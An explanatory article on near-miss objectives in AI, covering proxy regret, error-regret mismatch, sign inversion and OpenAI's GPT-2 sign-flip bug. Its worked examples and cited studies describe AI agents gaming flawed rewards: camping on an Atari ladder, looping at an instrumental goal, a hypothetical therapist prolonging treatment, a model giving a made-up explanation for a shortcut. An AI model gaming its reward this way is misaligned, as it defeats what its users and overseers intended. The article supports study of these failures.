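# Almost-right objectives: distance between what is specified and what results

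## What it means for two objectives to be close

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an objective is a function that scores every possible outcome. An agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, tries to bring about outcomes that score as high as possible on its objective. An outcome might be a single state of the world or a whole history of it. Engineers have to put the objective into a concrete form, such as an English sentence, a line of code, a list of numerical weights, or a trained neural network. This form is called the specification. Small mistakes in a specification sometimes do almost no harm, but sometimes they produce the opposite of what its writers intended.

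The true objective scores outcomes as the people concerned would score them. The proxy is the objective the agent actually pursues in its place. Proxies are much older than AI. In two everyday examples from Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), people care about education but measure test scores, or care about health but count their steps. Neth does not assume that anyone can write down the true objective. Comparing it with the proxy only requires that there be some fact about how good each outcome is.

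When an agent acts over many steps, researchers usually write the objective as a reward function, which gives a score at each step. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less, and the value of a policy is its average return. An agent maximises an objective by finding a policy with the highest possible value. Regret is the true value lost when the agent maximises the proxy instead of the true objective. It equals the highest value any policy can achieve under the true objective, minus the true value of the policy the agent follows.

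### Where the worry comes from

The idea that a nearly right objective might be nearly worthless took its current form in *Value is Fragile* (2009), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. He argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless human values shape it in detail and reliably. In the best-known example, a mind has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another imagined mind keeps the feelings that people enjoy but drops the requirement that they be about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. Yudkowsky limited the claim by adding that "not every single blow will shatter all value", though more than one possible blow would.

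Four years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, condensed the argument into a comparison in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). Getting a goal system 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value, just as dialling nine out of ten digits correctly does not reach somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted. The paper also changed the boredom example, extending the claim from missing values to wrongly weighted ones. In this version, an alien species dislikes repetition much less than humans do, and might still spend most of its computing power on one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours.

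Neither text offers a proof. Yudkowsky wrote that a full defence would involve about three quarters of the earlier posts on the blog, and he postponed it. The telephone comparison also assumes what needs to be shown, that neighbouring objectives lead to unrelated futures. Neighbouring phone numbers reach unrelated people because nobody assigns numbers according to how alike people are. People still disagree about whether human values are fragile in this sense.

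The phrase "near miss" came from people who worry mainly about suffering. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik uses it for an attempt to align an AI with human values that comes out mostly right but slightly wrong, possibly with disastrous results, and he cites a 2014 explanation by David Althaus. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, made near misses one of three classes of bad outcome. In a near miss, the builders knew the risks and tried to get things right, but they made mistakes and the result was bad or very bad. In accident reporting, a near miss is an incident that hurt nobody but easily could have. Tomasik notes that the AI sense is nearly the opposite, because an objective that slightly misses its target may cause a great deal of harm.

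### When two objectives are the same

If we replace an objective V with 2V + 3, the scores change, but an agent that maximises the new objective will act just as it would have under V. If outcome x scores above outcome y under V, it still does after both scores are doubled and increased by three. This holds for gambles too, because the average of the new scores is twice the old average plus three. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, so both scales give the same ranking of days by warmth. As Neth explains, decision theorists normally treat a utility function u as unique only up to changes of this kind, from u to au + b, where a is positive.

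The constant a must be positive. If it is zero, every outcome scores the same. If it is negative, every comparison reverses, so the best outcome under V is the worst under −V.

Other transformations, such as cubing all the scores, are less safe. Cubing keeps sure outcomes in order, but it can change the choice between gambles. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain outcome worth 1.2 and a coin flip between 0 and 2. On the original scores, the certain outcome is better because the coin flip averages only 1. After cubing, the coin flip is better because it averages 4, while the certain outcome is worth about 1.7.

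Raw numerical distance is a poor guide to how close two objectives are. Skalse and Abate (2024) give two examples in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a study of how to infer objectives from behaviour. Multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant can make it arbitrarily distant from the original, yet it still ranks all policies the same way. Multiplying a reward function by a tiny number ε and, separately, by −ε produces two functions that are almost identical numerically but rank policies in opposite orders, unless the original scored every policy alike.

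Regret also depends on the units of V, so doubling V doubles the regret. Skalse and Abate remove this dependence by dividing regret by the gap between the best and worst values that any policy can reach. The resulting ratio does not change when V becomes 2V + 3.

### Four things that "close" can mean

Two objectives are close in specification if a small edit turns one into the other, such as changing one character of code, flipping one bit in memory or slightly adjusting a weight. The set of possible specifications is the parameter space, and closeness in specification means a small distance within it. This is the most natural reading of MIRI's "90% right". Typing errors and hardware faults also occur in this space.

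Two objectives are close in scores, rather than in text, if they give equal or nearly equal numbers to most outcomes when put on a common scale. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) use such a measure in the simplest model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They score outcomes from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best, draw outcomes uniformly at random, and measure how often the human's score and the agent's score differ.

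Two objectives are close in ranking if they order most pairs of outcomes, or most pairs of policies, the same way. Comparing them this way does not require a common scale.

Finally, a proxy is close to the true objective in result if maximising it yields nearly as much true value as maximising the true objective would. People who have to live with the outcome care about this kind of closeness. It concerns the outcome space, the set of states or histories the agent could bring about, and is measured by regret.

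Two reward functions that rank all policies the same way have the same optimal policies. The converse is false, as Skalse and Abate point out, because two reward functions can share optimal policies and still rank many other policies differently. A near-perfect match in ranking doesn't guarantee the same results. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. The humans give 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings that make one train turn, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. The agent's scores match the humans' in the first three cases, but it gives the crash 1.0, so maximising its score produces the crash.

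In that example, the single wrong score reverses three of the six possible comparisons, but that share shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. Moving one outcome from the bottom of a list of n to the top reverses n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, a share of 2/n. With a thousand outcomes, 99.8% of comparisons are correct, yet the agent still pursues the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist under various conditions, but leave open how likely training is to produce one.

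The forum post *On the fragility of values* places the danger in the initial definition of values, and holds that values are "reasonably robust" once fully spelled out as a utility function. The railway example counts against this second claim, because the agent's values there are fully spelled out but one entry is wrong, and that error is fatal.

### A budget of ten

An invented example makes it possible to put numbers on several kinds of error at once. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 to divide among health h, freedom f, comfort c and causing pain p. It may also spend on other things. The true objective is

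V = √h + √f + √c − p.

The square roots give diminishing returns. The first unit of health adds 1, and it takes three more units to add another 1. Each unit of pain subtracts 1. Maximising V means spending nothing on pain and splitting the budget equally, 3.33 each, for a true value of 5.48. The worst use of the budget is to put all of it into pain, which gives −10, so the full range is 15.48.

Now suppose somebody doubles comfort's weight by mistake, so the agent maximises √h + √f + 2√c − p. The agent shifts money until a little more spending would add the same amount everywhere. Extra spending adds value at the rate 1/(2√h) for health, 1/(2√f) for freedom and 1/√c for comfort. These rates are equal when f equals h and √c is twice √h, which makes c four times h. Health and freedom therefore each get a sixth of the budget, or 1.67, and comfort gets the remaining 6.67. By the true objective,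 that allocation is worth 1.29 + 1.29 + 2.58 = 5.16. People get too much comfort and too little health and freedom, and they lose about 6% of the value they could have had.

Suppose instead that the slip is in the sign before p, so the agent maximises √h + √f + √c + p. Every unit spent on pain adds exactly 1 to the agent's score. Health adds to the score faster than that only while 1/(2√h) is above 1, meaning h is below 0.25, and the same goes for freedom and comfort. So the agent puts 0.25 into each of the three good things and the remaining 9.25 into pain. The true value is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 9.25 = −7.75.

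The table lists the other cases. In the row on reported comfort, the agent maximises how comfortable people say they are. It can raise this by providing comfort or by devoting an amount t to persuasion, which raises it three times as much per unit. The last column gives regret as a share of the full range.

| Error | What the agent maximises | How it spends the 10 | True value | Regret, share of range |
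|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | √h + √f + √c − p | h, f, c = 3.33 each | 5.48 | 0% |
| Comfort's weight doubled | √h + √f + 2√c − p | h, f = 1.67 each; c = 6.67 | 5.16 | 2% |
| Freedom dropped | √h + √c − p | h, c = 5 each | 4.47 | 6% |
| Comfort replaced by reported comfort | √h + √f + √(c + 3t) − p | h, f = 2 each; t = 6 | 2.83 | 17% |
| Unrelated goal | number of paperclips | all on paperclips | 0 | 35% |
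| Pain's sign flipped | √h + √f + √c + p | h, f, c = 0.25 each; p = 9.25 | −7.75 | 85% |
| Whole sign flipped | −(√h + √f + √c − p) | p = 10 | −10 | 100% |

The size of the edit does not predict the damage. Doubling comfort's weight adds one character and produces a regret of 2% of the range, while flipping pain's sign changes one character and produces a regret of 85%. Putting the 2 in front of the whole bracketed formula instead would have caused no regret, because 2V and V are the same goal. Replacing everything with paperclips is the largest edit in the table, but it does less harm than either sign error.

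Agreement in scores is also a poor measure of closeness. The objective with pain's sign flipped gives the correct score to every allocation that contains no pain, while the objective with comfort's weight doubled gives a wrong score to every allocation that contains any comfort. Someone who tested both on ordinary, painless allocations would accept the first, which is disastrous, and reject the second, which is nearly harmless.

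A specification can also rank some allocations wrongly without causing any regret. Suppose that it makes pain five times as bad as it really is. Compare spending 3 on each good thing and 1 on pain with spending the whole 10 on health. Under the true objective, the mixed allocation scores 4.20 and the health-only allocation scores 3.16. The faulty objective reverses this ranking by lowering the mixed allocation's score to 0.20. But the agent would choose neither allocation. Whatever the penalty for pain, its best choice is to spend nothing on pain and split the money equally among the good things, so the regret is zero.

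Distances between numerical weights are no more reliable than counts of characters. The correct weight on pain is −1. If it drifts upwards, the result stays the same past zero and up to about 0.27, because the good things are still the better choice. That drift of more than 1.2 does no damage, but a further drift of less than 0.25 turns a good result into a terrible one, with the true value falling to 3.33 at a weight of 0.3 and to −4 at 0.5.

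*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research note from the group Dovetail, says that small changes usually have small effects, though it describes a minus sign in front of a value specification as "essentially a one-bit change" that yields the worst possible optimised outcome. When the objective is a smooth bowl or dome over its parameters, a slight change in the parameters moves the best point only slightly. Comfort's weight in the budget example behaves this way. If the error in it were 10% instead of 100%, the loss would be about 0.1% of the attainable value.

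How much an omission matters also depends on how the true objective combines its parts. Dropping freedom was a mild error because V adds its terms, so plenty of health and comfort can make up for having no freedom. Suppose instead that the true objective is √(h × f × c) − p, which multiplies the three good things. The best allocation is again an equal split, now worth 6.09. If the specification leaves freedom out, the agent again spends 5 on health and 5 on comfort, but the true value is now zero. Yudkowsky's boredom example needs something like the multiplying case, where losing one ingredient makes the others worthless, while a sceptic about fragility has roughly the adding case in mind.

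## How maximising turns a small difference into a large one

Some small errors in an objective are certain to cause only a small loss. If the proxy P and the true objective V use the same scale, and their scores never differ by more than ε on any outcome the agent can reach, then maximising P loses at most 2ε of true value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a short proof. The bound is 2ε because P can underrate the truly best outcome by at most ε and overrate the outcome the agent picks by at most ε.

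- V(x) ≤ P(x) + ε, because the proxy understates x by at most ε.
- P(x) ≤ P(y), because y has the highest proxy score.
- P(y) ≤ V(y) + ε, because the proxy overstates y by at most ε.

If a proxy's score is never off by more than ε, then V(x) ≤ V(y) + 2ε, where V is the true score, x is the best outcome and y is the outcome the proxy scores highest. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε, and the loss can come close to that limit. Suppose two outcomes truly score 0.90 and 0.81, and the proxy, off by 0.05 in opposite directions, scores them 0.85 and 0.86. The agent picks the second and loses 0.09, just under the limit of 0.10.

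The bound also covers agents that act over many steps. If each reward is off by at most ε and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a policy's value is off by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can make a policy's value off by 1, so the regret can reach 2. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can be as high as 100, so the regret is at most 2% of the range of possible values.

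The proof requires only that the proxy not understate the best outcome by much or overstate the chosen outcome by much. Errors at other outcomes make no difference, which is why making pain five times too bad did no harm in the budget example. But nobody knows which outcome the agent will choose until it has maximised the proxy, so a guarantee given in advance has to cover every reachable outcome, including untested ones.

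Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an error may look small on tested cases and be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches. The budget example with pain's sign flipped fits this description, because the error is twice the amount spent on pain. It is zero for every painless allocation and 20 when the whole budget goes on pain. The bound then permits a loss of 40, which rules nothing out because the full range is only 15.48. The bound can also be far larger than the actual loss. Doubling comfort's weight changes the score by up to √10, or 3.16, which permits a loss of 6.3, but the actual loss was about 0.3.

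### The best score moves smoothly, but the choice can jump

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) has an example of how a small change in an objective can reverse what an agent does. The reward is c times the agent's position, so the agent goes right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Suppose the track runs from −1 to 1. As c falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the best achievable score drops from 0.01 to 0, then rises back to 0.01. The agent goes to the right-hand end as long as c is above zero, and to the left-hand end once c is below it.

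If no outcome's score changes by more than ε, the highest score also changes by at most ε. But the outcome that achieves it can change greatly, because two very different outcomes may have nearly equal scores. When there are finitely many outcomes and the best one leads the next by g, errors smaller than g/2 do not change which outcome is chosen, but larger errors can switch the choice to a very different one.

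Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves versions of this for reward functions. If every situation has a single best action, and still has one after any small change to the rewards, the best policy changes continuously with the rewards. If several actions tie, an arbitrarily small change can make any one of them the only best action. To show this, Xu raises the long-run score of one tied action by a tiny amount and works backwards to a reward function that produces those scores. The rewards need to change by at most (1 + γ) times that amount.

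When two actions tie under the proxy, a jump from one to the other can do harm only if they differ under the true objective. Xu gives the example of a language model that earns reward only for correct final answers. Sound reasoning and a shortcut with a made-up explanation then earn the same reward, so a small penalty for long answers could decide between them. Engineers can use the same effect deliberately, by adding a small reward that breaks the tie in favour of the behaviour they want. Xu also shows that rewarding some randomness in the agent's choices makes the policy change smoothly but lowers its score somewhat. These theorems describe exactly optimal policies, which trained language models only approximate, so they show that sudden shifts are possible but not how often to expect them.

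### Round regions and flat ones

The loss also depends on the shape of the set of outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose the agent can choose any point in a disc of radius 1, and the true objective is how far the point lies from the centre in a certain direction. The best point is on the rim in that direction. If the proxy's direction is off by 10 degrees, the agent picks a point 10 degrees further round the rim, where the true value is cos 10°, or 98.5% of the maximum. With an error of 20 degrees, the true value is still 94% of the maximum.

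A lemma in *Convergence of the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) shows that in any region whose boundary curves everywhere, the best point also moves by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the objective's direction.

In a region with straight sides, an objective of this kind always reaches its highest score at a corner. Turning the arrow slightly usually has no effect, because the same corner is still the best. But when the arrow is perpendicular to a side, the two ends of that side tie, and any further turn moves the best point to the other end. For example, suppose the region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the true objective is height. The best point is the top corner, at height 1. If the proxy's arrow leans to the right, the best point switches at about 5.7 degrees, so an agent following the proxy still goes to the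 top corner at 5 degrees but goes to (10, 0) at 10 degrees, where the height is zero, the lowest in the triangle.

A region without corners can also be this sensitive. In an ellipse 20 wide and 2 high, if the proxy's direction is off by 10 degrees, the agent reaches only 49% of the maximum height above the centre. A wide, low region offers little height to gain, so even a slight tilt in the proxy lets the agent raise its proxy score more by moving sideways than by moving up.

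### Treating means as ends

The region also has corners and flat sides when an agent acts step by step in a world with finitely many states. Here, each point in the region is a combination of the long-run shares of time that the agent can spend in each state by following some policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built an example in which the region as a whole is also very flat.

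The example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0 per step. The instrumental goal gives −1, a slight penalty, but it is the only way to reach the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M. In each state the agent can choose "move" or "stay". Moving from the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability q and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal. From there the agent returns to the common state, whatever it chooses.

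The best policy is to keep moving. A round trip takes an average of 1/q steps in the common state, plus one step in each of the other two, and earns M − 1, so the average reward per step is (M − 1)/(1/q + 2). The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step forever.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it pays a small positive reward k at the instrumental goal. Under the proxy, staying there earns k per step, while a round trip earns k + M over 1/q + 2 steps, so staying scores higher per step if k is greater than qM/(1 + q). Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with k = M/20, which reverses the choice only if q is below 1/19. With M = 20, the proxy pays 1 at the instrumental goal and gives the following results.

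| q | Average steps per round trip | Proxy average, moving | Proxy average, staying | What the agent does | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12 | 1.75 | 1 | Keeps moving | 1.58 |
| 1/15 | 17 | 1.24 | 1 | Keeps moving | 1.12 |
| 1/19 | 21 | 1 | 1 | Either | 0.90 or −1 |
| 1/30 | 32 | 0.66 | 1 | Stays | −1 |
| 1/100 | 102 | 0.21 | 1 | Stays | −1 |

The paper's diagrams use q = 1/15. At that value, a reward of 1 does no harm, and the agent stops moving only if k exceeds 1.25.

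These results are consistent with the 2ε bound. The proxy is wrong by 2 in one state, so the bound permits a loss of up to 4, and the actual loss at q = 1/30 is 1.59. The error is small relative to the reward of 20 but large relative to the best average reward the agent can achieve. That average is only 0.59 per step, because the agent can collect the 20 only once in about 32 steps.

Marklund and colleagues also draw the example as a triangle whose corners stand for spending all the agent's time in one of the three states. The achievable combinations form a much flatter triangle along its base, because no policy can spend much time at the terminal goal (at most one step in 17 when q = 1/15). The true reward function is an arrow that points almost straight up, towards the terminal goal, as does the line perpendicular to the flat triangle's upper right side. If the proxy's arrow leans past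 that line, the point that maximises the proxy jumps to the corner where the agent spends all its time at the instrumental goal.

The mistake in the proxy can arise naturally, because people value some states for what they lead to, and a proxy may treat that value as reward. A state's value here is the extra reward the agent can expect in future from being there, compared with its average. With M = 20 and q = 1/15, the instrumental goal is worth 16.8 more than the common state, and the terminal goal is worth 18.9 more. The two goals have nearly the same value, although the instrumental goal's reward is −1 and the terminal goal's is 20.

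Theorem 1 of the paper concerns proxies that mix reward with value. For any minimum share of value in the mixture, however small, maximising the proxy yields −1, the worst possible average, in three-state environments of this kind where M is large enough and q is small enough. For a share of 10%, the proof shows that M above 900 and q below 1/30 are sufficient. Because the choice of environment depends on the share, the theorem doesn't imply that every amount of mixing is dangerous in every environment. With M = 20 and q = 1/15, the agent keeps moving only if value makes up less than about 13% of the mixture.

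Learning a reward function from human choices can produce this error. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function on the assumption that they prefer the clip that contains more reward. But people also care about where a clip ends. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure. People would prefer a clip of the robot approaching the treasure to one of it moving away, even if it reaches the treasure in neither.

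Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding the value of the last state to the rewards collected before it. Suppose each comparison is between two clips, each a single step from the same starting state. The starting reward is then the same in both, so only the values of the end states affect the choice. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the fitted reward function equals the value function plus a constant, so the program has learned value instead of reward. In the three-state example, the agent that maximises this function ends up with −1 for every q between 0 and 1, provided M exceeds a threshold that is only 1.08 when q is 1/15. With longer clips, the program would learn a mixture of reward and value.

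Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games using learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to cross a ladder to get a key, and the trained agent stopped at the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues explain that the reward function rewarded progress towards the key in itself. The agent could stand on the ladder indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

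They expect trouble wherever a highly rewarding state is hard to revisit and an unrewarding state on the way to it is easy to revisit. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist may earn more proxy reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a more general result to later work. Van Roy describes a possible remedy: assume that choices depend on both reward and value, and learn the two separately.

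### Errors that are small on average

Tests usually measure a proxy's average error over sampled outcomes. That average can be tiny even if a few errors are enormous, and a maximising agent chooses whichever outcome has the highest proxy score, however rare it is. A proxy can therefore have low average error but high regret, which is known as error-regret mismatch.

Cross and colleagues asked how low the error rate must be to rule out the worst case. They call a proxy catastrophic if the true value falls to its minimum as optimisation grows without limit, whatever the starting point or method of optimisation. Their finite model has N states, with scores from 0 to 1. If the human scores are not all equal and no state gets a perfect 1, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when the permitted error rate is at least 1/N. A lower rate permits no errors at all. Their proof changes the worst state's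 score to 1, as in the railway example.

Perfect states offer some protection against a catastrophic proxy. No score can go above 1, so raising the worst state to 1 only makes it tie with a perfect one. To be catastrophic, a proxy must also get every perfect state wrong. With k perfect states and at least three different human scores, the threshold becomes (k + 1)/N. The table shows the original railway and a variant in which people consider the straight route perfect.

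| Setting of the switches | Human score | Agent's score, one error | Human score, straight route perfect | Agent's score, two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

This protection depends on the ceiling. If the agent's scores could exceed 1, a single error would always be enough.

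A junction with two switches has four settings, so one could check them all. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so a single wrong score is an error rate of less than one in a million. If 10,000 random tests find no error, they show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.03%, which could mean up to about 300 wrong settings.

The second model of Cross and colleagues has a continuous world, in which a state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. Scores vary continuously from 0 at the worst state to 1 at the best. The test samples states at random, and the proxy passes if its score is rarely off by more than a set tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic proxy always passes, however small the tolerance and however rare the permitted errors beyond it.

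A proxy that passes the test but has its only maximum at the worst state can be built by altering the true objective in three steps. The first step lowers the highest scores and raises the lowest by at most half the tolerance, so that no state scores 1 but the change is too small for the test to detect. The second adds a thin spike at the worst state, rising to 1, which becomes the proxy's only maximum. The third adds a thin downward spike elsewhere, so that the proxy still has a state that scores 0. Both spikes can be made narrow enough to keep the chance of sampling them below the permitted failure rate. At the tip of the upward spike, the proxy is wrong by the full range of the scale, so the 2ε bound does not apply.

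Testing the worst state hardly helps because, as Cross and colleagues point out, a proxy that is correct there can still lead the agent to states that are almost as bad. When the world has many dimensions, the spikes don't have to be thin to be hard to find. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 fills less than a billionth of the cube of possible states, so uniform random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

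A limit on how steeply scores can change would rule out thin spikes. If neither objective can change by more than L per unit of distance, and the error at a tested state is at most e, then the error at any state within distance h of it is at most e + 2Lh. Testing enough states would therefore give the uniform bound that the 2ε result requires. But a grid with a spacing of 0.1 takes 11 tests in one dimension and about 26 billion in ten.

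Language models raise the same problem when a program generates N replies, scores them with a trained reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this procedure, called best-of-N, and measures the reward model's error by averaging the squared error over the replies the language model typically writes. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward model is correct except that one reply in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score. The average squared error is 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01, which looks excellent. The chance of getting at least one such reply is 0.1% with ten replies, but 63% with 10,000.

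Huang and colleagues prove that no way of selecting replies avoids this problem in general. Their lower limit on regret depends on coverage, meaning how often the language model already writes good replies. If it writes them with probability 1/C, every selection method has a case in which the regret is at least √C/4 times the root-mean-square error. With an error of 0.01, that limit is 0.25, a quarter of the scale, when C is 10,000, but only 0.01 when C is 16. A small average error is therefore more reassuring when good replies are common.

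Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring a reward model's error by squared error, because doubling all its scores changes the squared error but not which reply wins. Instead, they measure error by how often the reward model puts two typical replies in the wrong order, and success by how often the chosen reply beats a typical one. By these measures, best-of-N is as good as any method if N is well chosen, although too large an N still leads to bad replies with high scores. But their measure of success counts a disastrous losing reply the same as a slightly disappointing one, and they acknowledge that a small error in ordering doesn't guarantee a small loss of true reward.

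Another approach is to measure a reward model's error on the replies the agent will give after optimisation. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that engineers train reward models on one set of replies and then use them on the replies that optimisation favours, so it gives more weight to errors on high-reward replies.

### Whether training would find such a proxy

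Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. They call the proxy with spikes "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values.

Random errors would usually have a milder effect. Suppose a world has a million states, the best of which scores 0.9, and a proxy replaces 1,000 of the scores (0.1%), chosen at random, with random numbers between 0 and 1. At least one of those numbers is almost certain to be above 0.9, so the agent will go to one of the states that the proxy gets wrong. On average, that state is as good as one picked at random. People lose everything they could have gained from optimisation, but they don't usually get the worst state.

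But errors in learned rewards needn't be random. In the three-state example, if people choose the way Marklund and colleagues assume, a common training method given unlimited data produces a reward function that leads to the worst possible result. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because the error comes from the method's wrong assumption about what people's choices mean.

Estimating how likely a catastrophic proxy is requires knowing the probability of each proxy that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest starting from the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions, but add that each function's probability would then depend heavily on the language used to measure simplicity. In most languages, a spike at an arbitrary point takes extra code to describe, so a preference for simplicity would make it less likely. That preference would barely reduce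 the probability of a flipped sign, which adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

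## Sign inversion: the opposite goal one symbol away

To steer an agent away from bad outcomes, an objective has to score them as well as good ones. A complete description of what is good therefore also specifies what is worst. If a program can search a million plans for the one with the highest score V, it can find the one with the lowest by running the same search on −V. Flipping the sign doesn't change the agent's knowledge of the world or its skill at planning, so a more capable agent gets closer to the minimum of V.

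How bad that minimum is depends on what the objective describes. In the budget example, where V = √h + √f + √c − p, flipping the whole sign makes the agent spend all 10 on pain, for a true value of −10. If the specification were only √h + √f + √c, with no term for pain, the sign-flipped agent would spend nothing on health, freedom or comfort, but it would have no preference between spending the money on pain and spending it on paperclips. It could still do terrible harm without aiming to. Whether the true value is 0 or −10 would depend on something outside the objective, such as the order in which the program tries its options.

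### Which sign is wrong

A sign error can affect the whole objective or only one term. *OptArgus* (2026) describes a system for catching the mistakes language models make when they turn business problems into mathematical ones, and it treats the two cases as separate errors. In its example of a single-term error, a warehouse must minimise the combined cost of shipping, storage and shortages. If the code subtracts the shortage penalty instead of adding it, every unfilled order lowers the calculated cost.

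In an invented example, customers want 100 units, shipping costs 2 per unit, and each missing unit carries a penalty of 10. The correct program ships everything at a cost of 200. With the penalty's sign flipped, shipping nothing appears to cost −1,000, so the program ships nothing. Changing "minimise" to "maximise" would reward every kind of cost, and the program might ship goods that nobody ordered until the warehouse was full. *OptArgus* notes that a wrong sign on one term is often harder to spot than a missing term, because someone checking the formula will find the term there.

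The damage from flipping a term's sign depends on how far that term can fall. In the budget example, flipping the sign before pain gave a true value of −7.75. Flipping the sign before freedom gives √h − √f + √c − p, and the agent spends nothing on freedom and 5 each on health and comfort. It does the same when the specification leaves freedom out, so the true value is 4.47 in both cases. Spending on freedom can't go below zero, so penalizing it can't reduce it any further than leaving it out does.

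Engineers can also get the direction of a training update wrong. Training changes a network's numbers in small steps, each in the direction that improves some measure of performance. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, reversing every step has the same effect as flipping the sign of the whole reward, because the slope of −R is minus the slope of R. In other kinds of training, the two errors have different effects. Suppose a program is learning to predict which of two replies people prefer, and 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B. The program adjusts the gap between the two replies' scores until it predicts 60%, then stops. If the labels on the data are swapped, it stops at 40%, with the opposite gap. Reversing the updates instead makes every step take the prediction further from 60%, so a prediction that starts at 50% falls towards zero and the gap grows without limit. A language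 model trained to predict text with reversed updates would give real text as little probability as possible, and so would write gibberish.

### The GPT-2 bug

The best-documented accident of this kind happened at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books cheerfully. Paid labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. They told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it expressed a positive attitude.

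High scores alone don't keep text readable. When the researchers trained a model for positive sentiment and nothing else, it wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model, which made the full reward

R = r − βk.

Here r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity k is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to write the text than the original model. If the trained model starts writing gibberish, which the original would almost never write, k becomes large and the reward falls.

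While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues remark that this would usually produce incoherent text. This is because −R is −r + βk, which rewards the model for straying from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the penalty changed sign twice, once on its own and once as part of the whole reward, and worked as intended.

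| Sign error | What training maximises | Text to expect |
|---|---|---|
| None | r − βk | Cheerful and natural |
| Penalty only | r + βk | Gibberish |
| Whole reward only | −r + βk | Gibberish |
| Penalty and whole reward | −(r + βk) = −r − βk | Natural, but as bad as possible by the labellers' standard |

The net effect of the two errors was to flip only the human judgements. Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the starting passage.

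A working penalty still allows this. In the paper's sentiment experiments, the researchers adjusted β to keep the average k at about 10. A model that writes only the kind of text the original would have written once in 22,000 attempts has an average k of 10, because 10 is the natural logarithm of about 22,000. If the faulty run had the same limit, the model could write only one rare kind of text, as long as that text was fluent.

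OpenAI has never published the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by a forum user called Writer, suggests that one deleted minus sign could have caused both errors if the program used the affected variable in two places. The script also describes how the labellers' disapproval would have made the problem worse, because every low rating taught the reward model more about what people disliked and the training then pushed GPT-2 towards it.

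The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a training run that was going wrong, just as a cord on Toyota's assembly lines lets any worker stop production.

The output was the worst only according to the reward model's scores, and it did little harm. But the instructions had identified one kind of text as especially bad, and the model produced exactly that kind. In 2022, researchers reported a similar reversal when they deliberately inverted a drug-discovery model's penalty for toxicity and it proposed harmful designs.

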